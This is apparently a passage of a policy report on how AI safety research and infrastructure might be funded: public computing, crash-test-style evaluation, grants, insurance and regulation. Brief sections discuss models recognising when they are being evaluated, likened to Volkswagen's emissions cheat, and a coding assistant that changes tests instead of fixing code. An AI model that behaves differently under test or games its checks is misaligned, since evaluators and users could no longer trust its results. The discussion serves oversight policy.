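The bill to make NAIRR permanent would give safety a firmer claim on its computing. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would reserve a "significant percentage" of computing for projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics or similar public concerns, and would favour them when demand exceeded supply. It does not define "significant". The House science committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026, but News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that Congress was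 unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the midterm elections, except perhaps a measure on electricity costs.

### Public AI models

Some researchers want the government to supply the model as well as the computer. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, propose "public AI", which they define as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a national agency, a public competitor to commercial chatbots, or something like a library that helps people use many different models.

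The main attraction for safety research is openness. Companies reveal little about how they build their systems, so an outsider who finds strange behaviour may not know whether it comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A public operator could show researchers a model's training data, internal workings and change records. Vincent and colleagues accept that full transparency could make misuse easier and that some models might need restricted access. They also think officials would regulate AI better if they had built some.

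The case is weaker where private or non-profit developers already share their work openly. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, gives NAIRR users its training data and evaluation software as well as its models. A public model would add the most if it were large enough to show behaviour that smaller open models lack, but a model that large would be expensive.

### Crash tests as a working example

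Car safety shows how a government can combine testing, public information and legal standards. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal minimum standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them and also rates cars for shoppers. It gets cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send a specially strengthened one, and pays independent laboratories to crash them. In the basic frontal test, a car hits a solid wall at 35 miles an hour with dummies in the front seats. Sensors measure the forces on the dummies' heads, chests and legs, and NHTSA converts the results into a star rating.

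Anyone can read NHTSA's crash-test ratings for free, and since 2007 they have had to appear on the price label of new cars. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to do better than the law requires, and the legal test can later be raised to match the rating test. When NHTSA began the ratings in the late 1970s, it ran the rating test at 35 miles an hour, while the legal frontal test was run at 30. A rule issued in 2000 raised the legal test speed for belted dummies to 35.

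Private money can support the same work. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs its own crash tests and publishes the results, because safer cars mean fewer claims. The Institute has also shown that manufacturers can design cars to suit a particular test. In 2012 it began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side too.

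Some of this would transfer to AI. A public tester could open an ordinary customer account, test the model and publish the result. But the model would stay on the company's servers, where the company could recognise the tester's account or change the model overnight. The tester would need a fixed copy and a way to confirm that customers were using the same one. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would help, but the company could still change the model's behaviour by altering its instructions, filters or tools.

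Frequent updates also raise the cost of testing. A car's design usually stays much the same for several years, so one test informs millions of purchases. If a company updates its AI model every month, a test that takes three months is out of date before it is finished. Testers could run cheap automated tests on every version and save slow ones, such as trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, for large changes, though someone would still have to decide which changes count as large.

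A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, although recognition alone doesn't prove that it behaves differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it, and the deception began to come to light when researchers measured exhaust on the open road. The equivalent for AI would be to study samples of real use, with personal details removed, and compare them with the test results.

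Crash ratings also work because the person who buys the car is likely to be sitting in it. Protection for other people has moved more slowly. European testers began rating cars on how badly they would injure pedestrians in 1997, but NHTSA decided to add such a test only in 2024. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who, like pedestrians, never chose the product. Published ratings would help a business avoid an unreliable model, but they would put much less pressure on a company to stop its model from helping someone make a virus. For that risk, the tests would have to support a legal minimum standard for safety.

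### What lighthouses show about user fees

If safety facilities are excludable, their users might pay for them. Economists have argued over a similar question about lighthouses. Writers from John Stuart Mill to Samuelson used them as an example of a service that government must supply, because every passing ship sees the light whether it pays or not.

In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Ronald Coase described how private investors had built lighthouses in England and Wales since the seventeenth century, with agents collecting dues from ships in port. In 1820 private owners still ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses. Coase concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of something only a government could provide.

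David Van Zandt replied in *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993) that the owners had depended on the state. The Crown gave them exclusive rights, fixed the dues and made ships pay. Elodie Bertrand, in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing* (2006), likewise argued that this was not really private provision, and that it was inefficient. The monopolies were valuable. Parliament decided in 1836 to bring the lights under one public body, Trinity House, and buying out the owner of the Skerries lighthouse, off Anglesey, cost about £445,000.

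Coase was right that private producers could build and run lighthouses, but his critics were right that collecting payment depended on officials. Ships had to enter a port, where officials could refuse to let them leave until they paid. A shared AI testing service would need a similar way to enforce payment. If companies had to pass its tests before selling to the government, for example, it could charge them for testing. If the tests were optional, a company with a dangerous model could skip them. Computing power is easier to charge for because the operator can block users who don't pay.

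Even where fees are possible, they may exclude users who could pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose a secured facility costs $40 million a year to keep open, plus $20,000 in staff time for each team that uses it. With 200 teams, a fee that covered all costs would be $220,000 per team. A university team that could pay only $60,000 would stay away, even though serving it would add just $20,000 to the facility's costs. If half the teams left because of the fee, it would rise to $420,000 for the rest, and more would leave.

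The usual answer is to pay the fixed cost from taxes, or from higher charges on users who can afford them. The CREATE AI Act roughly follows this approach by requiring a free tier and allowing cost-based charges for extra use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme for training data, in which a public trust would collect data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Because developers can collect the same data themselves, the scheme would need regulation or other incentives, and a way to check what each model was trained on.

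Fees could plausibly cover the extra cost of serving companies, and perhaps some of the fixed cost. They are unlikely to pay for incident databases or freely available standards, which do the most good when everyone uses them.

### Faster AI, ageing machines and neglected upkeep

Letting people use infrastructure for unplanned purposes is less attractive when some of those purposes are dangerous. A researcher can use public computing time to make models more capable as easily as to make them safer, and the two kinds of work overlap. Making models more capable is an intended use of NAIRR, whose first goal is to accelerate AI discovery and innovation.

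A public computing programme with a few per cent of one large company's chips, divided among hundreds of projects, is unlikely to speed up frontier AI development much. But it also has too few chips for safety researchers to run experiments at the scale of the largest models. Reserving a fixed share of the computing for safety would improve the balance of benefit to risk, provided that reviewers could stop applicants from relabelling ordinary AI research as safety work. Incident databases and secured access carry less of this risk because they are harder to use for training a stronger model.

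Public facilities also fall behind private ones. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI must be competitive or "risk irrelevance", although they think a weaker system could still give officials experience and scientists something to study. The recent awards for the Operations Center, regional hubs and data systems total $218 million, about a twelfth of the Task Force's budget, while the companies have continued to expand. A government that tried to match the companies' computing power would need a budget closer to the defence budgets Hammond had in mind. It could get more for its money by negotiating access to the companies' models, since researchers can inspect a frontier model without training one.

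Upkeep may be the infrastructure model's most serious weakness. Politicians can get credit for opening a new supercomputer, but few voters notice when an operator replaces ageing chips or retires a test that has leaked. The CREATE AI Act specified no amount of funding when Obernolte introduced it. The bill would let NAIRR accept donations, but companies can stop giving when their interests change. It would also let NAIRR keep the fees it collects, and lighthouses are a more encouraging precedent for that. Trinity House still runs the lights of England and Wales on dues from ships that call at port, so their maintenance does not compete with schools and hospitals for tax money each year.

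## The case for public grants to independent researchers

A university team can have free access to a public computer but no money to pay anyone to use it. A public grant can pay researchers and let them largely choose what to study. The standard argument for such grants comes from three works published between 1945 and 1962, and it concerns basic research, which scientists do to understand something, usually without a particular product in mind.

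### Why companies pay for too little research

Vannevar Bush, who directed the American government's research office during the Second World War, argued for public funding of basic research in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), his report to the president. He wrote that nobody can predict what a single investigation in basic science will find, but that some fraction of many investigations is sure to produce something useful. Important discoveries often come from people who were looking for something else. Companies need commercial results, so they will apply new knowledge but won't pay for enough of the research that produces it, and the state should therefore pay. But officials can't predict the results any better than companies can, so Bush wanted to rely on "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice".

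Vannevar Bush proposed an agency that would follow five rules. It would have stable funds for years at a time, and its leaders would be people who understood research. It would give grants and contracts to outside organisations and run no laboratories of its own. Universities would control their own staff and methods, and the agency would answer to the president and Congress. Bush made a partial exception for military research. He thought only the government could pay for it, because it was secret and much of it had no commercial value, but he wanted civilians to direct the long-range work. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 on broadly similar lines.

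Richard Nelson gave an economic argument for Bush's claim about companies in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). One of his examples was Louis Pasteur, who gave some chickens a weak culture of cholera and later found that a fresh culture did not harm them. That accident led towards vaccines for many diseases. A poultry company that had paid for the experiment could have sold healthier chickens, but most of the benefit would have gone to other people. Nelson concluded that a company with many kinds of product is more likely to fund basic research, because it has more ways to use an unexpected result. Frontier AI companies partly fit this description, since they sell general-purpose models. They do fund alignment research, but Nelson's theory implies that they will fund less of it than its value to everyone would justify.

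Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons why private spending on research is too low. The first is risk. A company can't insure itself against failed research, because it would have less reason to succeed if it were paid either way. A large company can only partly spread the risk across many small projects.

Discoveries are also hard to own and sell. A buyer can't judge what a discovery is worth without learning what it is, and then has no need to pay for it. Patents help only in part. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists heat. It might charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but an inventor who then tests related metals is also using the discovery, and no practical patent law could make every such inventor pay.

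Arrow's remaining reason is that information is non-rival, so a company that can charge for a discovery excludes people who could have used it at almost no cost. If a team found a signal inside AI models that appears when an answer is deceptive, but kept the method secret or charged a high fee, some developers would release models without the check. Arrow concluded that government, or another body that does not need to make a profit, should finance research.

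Arrow also advised funders to support many approaches at first and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in, because researchers know least about which approaches are promising when a field is young. This works only if researchers can see the results of each other's projects. Alignment research is at that early stage, so Arrow's advice is more relevant to it than to the routine testing of finished models.

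In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson admitted that his argument had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research, since American law had come to allow patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also been wrong to think that basic researchers pay little attention to practical uses. He now thought that most modern science belongs to fields such as cancer research, which seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. Interpretability research also seeks understanding largely for practical ends.

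His more serious criticism was that the failure of markets does not explain why another institution would succeed. Arrow's theory gives officials good reason to expect too little private research, but it does not show that a grant committee will choose well. Arrow himself left open how much a government should spend and how it could get researchers to use the money efficiently. If the government pays their costs regardless of results, they have less incentive to be efficient, as defence contractors do under similar terms, but if it pays only for success, they bear the risk again.

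### The Alignment Project

The main working example in AI safety is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. By February 2026, new backers had raised the Alignment Project's total to £27 million.

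The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Researchers could also receive computing time and advice from the institute's staff.

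The winners are trying very different approaches, much as Arrow recommended. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules, incentives and deliberate forgetting might shape an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

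*The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's official call for applications, gave researchers less freedom than Bush wanted. It set two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Applicants chose their own methods. That seems a sensible compromise for a funder that wants to reduce a particular danger, since total freedom could produce good science that has no bearing on it.

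The project does worse on Bush's rule about stable funding, which was that the funding agency should be able to commit money for five years or longer. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* website later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician could reasonably accept one grant on these terms, but it would be risky to build a career in alignment around the next one.

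### Whether company money makes researchers less independent

The Alignment Project's backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project's announcements do not give the other companies' shares, so the public cannot tell how much of the fund comes from businesses that build or sell the systems under study.

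OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that had already passed review. This is plausible, since OpenAI joined when the process was well under way. A pooled fund also puts a public body between the company and the researcher. OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship has no such intermediary. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), the fellowship offers outside researchers six months of stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models.

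A company can still influence research without choosing who receives grants. If the institute hopes for another £5.6 million, it has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass OpenAI. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the incentive would exist even if everyone behaved honestly. The fund could weaken that incentive by publishing every contribution and asking companies to commit their money several years ahead.

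Access to models may matter more than money. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders can contribute conceptual and theoretical ideas that do not fit a company's plans. This is a fair description of the present, but if funders treat the division as permanent, companies will be left to examine their own newest models. A researcher who wants to check OpenAI's safety tests needs access to OpenAI's models, whoever pays the researcher's salary. Grants would therefore give researchers more independence if they came with secured model access, which a shared public facility could provide.

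Personal ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field. The project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the grant winners. The board guides the project, but separate reviewers assessed the proposals, which reduces the conflict of interest. Published rules on when advisers must stand aside would reduce it further.

### What experts thought $10 million could buy

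Even a funder that leaves methods to researchers has to decide which problems to fund. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs worked in universities, and only one worked mainly for a government. Each respondent rated only the areas they knew, about five on average.

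For each area, respondents scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called these scores importance and tractability and multiplied their averages, for a maximum of 25 points.

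| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed or that a model hides | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Controlling who can use a model and securing its interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

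All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. This suggests that a modest fund could find worthwhile projects, although people may overrate the field they work in. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. The search for missed or hidden abilities scored slightly lower, but 16 people rated it, so its score is more trustworthy.

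The low tractability score for access control shows a limit of the grant model. Respondents thought the problem important but doubted that $10 million would do much about it. Access control requires large-scale engineering inside the organisations that hold the models, so a university grant is a poor fit.

Survey respondents ranked practical testing and monitoring near the top and theoretical work near the bottom. The Alignment Project, by contrast, funds a good deal of mathematics, learning theory and economics. The survey is weak evidence against that choice, because respondents were judging measurable progress within two years, and a theory that would take ten years to become useful would do badly on that measure however valuable it was. Bush warned that research stops being basic if its funders expect immediate results.

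### Letting contributions guide the grants

A government can also add public money to whatever others contribute. In the earlier example, the first three $10 million blocks of research were worth $6 million, $4 million and $2 million to each of five AI companies. If the government pays half, a block costs a company $5 million, and one company acting alone would buy the first block. If the government adds $4 for every $1, a block costs the company $2 million, and it would be willing to buy all three, which is the efficient amount for the five companies together. But the government has to know that there are five beneficiaries to choose the right rate.

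Quadratic funding adjusts the rate automatically. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl set out the method in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). If n contributors give the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

and the government pays the difference between F and the private contributions. Suppose that one company gives $1 million to project A, while four companies give $250,000 each to project B. Both projects have attracted $1 million.

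| | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Public top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, one contributor | 1,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| Project B, four contributors | 4 × 500 = 2,000 | $4 million | $3 million |

Project B gets more because four companies have shown they value it. If one of them gives an extra dollar, the project's funding rises by about $4. In general, an extra dollar from contributor i raises the total by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. Each contributor keeps giving until that increase is worth only one dollar to it. At that point, its benefit from one more dollar of research is √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars. Across all contributors, these fractions add up to one, so the combined benefit of the last dollar of research equals its cost, as Samuelson's condition requires.

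Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, recommends the method for AI safety research, with AI developers as the contributors. He notes that it would need defences against fraud and collusion. If the company behind project A could pass itself off as four companies, it would turn its $1 million into $4 million. A handful of developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. The cost to the government is hard to predict, since 16 companies giving $62,500 each would raise a project's total to $16 million. A fund with a fixed budget would have to scale the payments down, and the result would no longer be exactly efficient.

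The bigger problem is that developers would support research useful to them. A project that might expose a flaw in all their models could attract no contributions and therefore no match. To address this, Trout proposes charging developers fees that rise with the danger their models pose, so that they gain from any research that makes the public safer. Without something like those fees, quadratic funding would suit tools that every developer wants but neglect independent criticism.

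### What economists have measured

It is hard to tell how much good public research money does, because governments tend to fund promising fields, which might have advanced anyway. The better studies therefore rely on differences in funding that arose for reasons unrelated to a field's promise.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such differences at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees organised by scientific field score the applications, and institutes organised mostly by disease fund the best until the money runs out. Two research areas with equally good applications can therefore receive different amounts. Azoulay and colleagues linked grants to later patents held by companies and estimated that an extra $10 million produced 2.3 more patents. An earlier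 version, summarised in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), estimated 3.1.

In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette (2018) points out that the study found no measurable crowding out, in which public money merely replaces private effort. She thinks the benefit to society is much less certain. It could be higher if companies also built on research their patents did not cite, or lower if some citations were a formality.

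Bush's claim that useful results come from unexpected places also has some support. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes Azoulay, Li and Sampat's review of more than 365,000 NIH grants. Just over 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, and basic research contributed to patents about as often as applied research did.

Small grants can help new companies too. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compares small firms that officials ranked just above and just below the cut-off for US Department of Energy research grants. The two groups were probably much alike. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased patenting and revenue. Later grants of about $1 million did much less. Howell concluded that the first grant worked mainly by paying for a prototype.

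In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied whether public money replaces private research spending. They compared industries across rich countries and firms within France, using changes in defence research budgets, which usually follow military needs more than an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Productivity also increased.

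*The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, estimates how significant changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War affected business productivity across the American economy over the next decade and more. Non-defence research raised productivity, with an implied return of 150% to 300%, while the results for defence research were much less clear. The estimated return depends on many assumptions about the long delays before research affects productivity, but even a return several times smaller would justify more spending.

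### When the money goes into higher pay

Austan Goolsbee gave a reason for caution in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country can't train many more scientists quickly. If the government suddenly spends more, employers compete for the same people and part of the money goes to raising their pay. Using American survey data on earnings, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that the usual estimates of the effects of research spending could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also had to pay more, so some of them could afford less research.

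His finding does not cancel the others. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents, so their estimate already allows for any money that went into higher pay. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity, which higher pay alone would not raise. His finding is a bigger problem for the result from Moretti and colleagues, because a company that pays its existing scientists more will report higher research spending even if it does no extra research.

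Goolsbee's problem would probably be severe in AI safety. O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers among the main obstacles to progress, and most experienced ones work for companies that can pay them far more than a university can. If such a researcher costs £500,000 a year to employ, the average Alignment Project grant would pay for less than 11 months. If the researcher's former company hired a replacement from another safety team, the grant would have added little research overall. It might still be worthwhile if the researcher could publish criticism that the company would have kept private.

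Grants will probably add more research when they bring in new people. Bush called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new knowledge, so he wanted scholarships alongside research grants. Training from scratch takes years, but an economist or mathematician can start on some alignment problems much sooner. The Alignment Project chose winners from many disciplines, which partly avoids a bidding war with AI companies, though these newcomers will need time to learn which problems matter. Money for computing also avoids the shortage of people, until researchers have more computing time than they can use.

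The measured benefits are harder to apply to AI safety. Patents are a reasonable sign of progress in medicine, but a good alignment method might never be patented, and its value would lie in preventing accidents. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more powerful models. If so, a grant for that research might raise both productivity and danger.

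A funder could still use Howell's method. In its first round, the Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so 41 came close but received no grant. If the institute kept the reviewers' scores, it could follow both groups for several years. It could then ask independent experts, without telling them who had received a grant, which teams had produced methods that developers or other researchers used. With so few projects, the comparison would detect only a large difference. It would also miss the value of a theory that took longer to prove useful.

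## The case for making AI companies and donors pay

When a government pays a mathematician to work on alignment, taxpayers cover part of the cost of making commercial products safe. Supporters of a fourth view think AI companies should pay instead, because a few identifiable companies build the systems that create the danger, and they earn money from those systems. Donors could fund useful work that no company wants to do.

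### The comparison with pollution

Suppose each tonne of pollution from a refinery does $40 of damage to its neighbours. If polluting is free, the refinery has no reason to spend even $10 to avoid releasing a tonne. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities like this. With a tax of $40 a tonne, the refinery would prevent every tonne it could for less than $40. Its fuel would also become more expensive, so people would buy less of it. A government could instead clean the air by paying for better chimneys, but the fuel would still sell for less than its full cost to society, and people would buy too much.

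If taxpayers fund safety research, an AI company can sell a risky model at a price that doesn't reflect the risk or the cost of reducing it. Companies are also well placed to do the research because they have the newest models and many of the most experienced researchers. They have a commercial reason to build systems that follow instructions, since few customers want a coding assistant that changes the tests instead of fixing the program.

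Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model in tonnes, as they can with pollution, so supporters of this view have looked for ways to charge companies without relying on an official to guess the right tax.

### Why liability fails for the largest accidents

One way to make AI companies pay is to require them to compensate the people they harm. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent, and courts need to measure the damage only after it happens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", wants product liability to discipline AI companies and opposes a system of government approval. The European Union's new liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat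 software as a product. An injured person must show that the software was defective but not that the developer was careless.

Liability works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose that a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 0.2% risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. It could halve the risk by spending $50 million a year. The precaution would reduce the expected damage by 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, so it is worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected saving is only $10 million. In general,

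developer's saving = fall in probability × the smaller of damage and assets.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A very rich company is judgment-proof only for very large disasters, but safety researchers worry most about those.

The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. It makes precautions slightly cheaper, because a company bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. If the risk of such an accident is 0.2%, each dollar of precaution still costs the developer about 99.8 cents on average.

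### How compulsory insurance could raise safety spending

An insurer that had to pay for the whole accident would charge the developer at least $200 million a year, which is 0.2% of $100 billion. If the developer spent $50 million on the precaution, the premium could fall to $100 million, a saving of $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this as drawing expected losses forward, so that a company pays a little every year for a disaster it could never pay for afterwards.

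The law would have to make the developer buy insurance. Without it, the accident costs the developer an average of only $20 million a year, so it would not choose to pay $200 million for the policy. The law would also have to require more than $40 billion of cover for the precaution to pay for itself, because each billion dollars of cover makes the precaution worth another $1 million a year in lower premiums, and the developer's own $10 billion is still at stake.

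Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies a similar rule in Texas, which required oil and gas producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that they would meet their environmental obligations. About 6% of producers, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, left the market almost immediately, and pollution fell sharply. This is good evidence that companies take too many risks when they can't pay for all the damage they might cause, and that a financial requirement can change their behaviour. But calculating a premium for AI catastrophes would be harder, because there is no record of them comparable to the data Texas has from thousands of wells.

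Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can make the company pay part of any loss, inspect its work, and refuse to cover it unless it meets certain standards. Insurers don't always do this well. Some have set premiums too low to win customers, and others have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or to hide information.

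According to Trout, insurance is most useful for catastrophes that harm people who are not the company's customers. Customers already give a developer some reason to improve its model, but bystanders have no such influence, as with crash ratings. Trout therefore recommends that the law require insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, the major developers would all belong to one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a financial interest in AI insurance but did not pay for his research.

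A mutual could also pay for safety research, such as the earlier $100 million programme that five AI companies each wanted the others to fund. If all five had to belong to the same mutual, it could fund the programme from their premiums, and none could opt out. Trout explains that American car insurers can pool money for crash research because a few large companies cooperate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

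Insurance would still leave some research without a funder. Trout lists large spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons why AI companies do too little safety research. A mutual insurer would count the benefits to its members, but not to foreign developers outside it or to victims whose losses exceeded the policy limit. It would also have little reason to fund theoretical research that might take 15 years to prevent an accident. Public grants would therefore still have a role even if companies paid for all the research that benefits them or their insurers.

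### A government fee for risks that nobody can insure

No private insurer could cover a disaster that killed a large part of humanity. In 2024, Trout proposed that the government act as the insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the danger, much like Pigou's tax. A government could not pay for human extinction either, but charging the fee beforehand could change what developers did.

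The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and also predicts what the other experts will answer. Experts earn more money if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who believes most of the others are honest does best by being honest too. A developer would still want its own fee to be low, so the government could ignore that developer's estimate when setting it.

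Trout contrasts this with American nuclear power, where the government set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed number, so running a plant more carefully did not lower the fee. His survey would improve on that only if the experts knew something about the risk. The scoring method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, but if most of them are wrong, the fee will be wrong too.

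The fees would help pay for Trout's quadratic funding scheme, so companies would bear much of the cost of the research even though a public body handled the money.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

A government can also require safety work before anyone gets hurt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to report serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they licensed, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the law would let the government block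 a model's training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Anthropic had already promised evaluators permanent access in September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Under the other two proposals, companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the law would limit how fast the whole industry could advance.

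Under such a law, developers would pay for their own risk assessments, and they could also pay the licensed testers, much as companies pay accountants to audit them. But a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by other inspectors. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this by choosing the testers itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

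*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which is when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit, often to keep competitors out. He had said in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, but that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He has also presented the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

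The worry about capture is reasonable. If the required tests and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. A law that applied only to frontier models would spare most small companies, though not a new company trying to reach the frontier. People who want more regulation have similar doubts about letting the industry design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

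Sacks and Amodei both want developers to be responsible for safety. Sacks would rely on courts after an accident, while Amodei would have officials check the models beforehand. Amodei has the better argument for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets, and compensation does little for people who have died. For smaller and more frequent harms, liability may well be cheaper and harder for industry to capture. A company's self-interest is a reason to read its proposals carefully, but it isn't evidence that the tests would fail.

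### What companies and donors already supply

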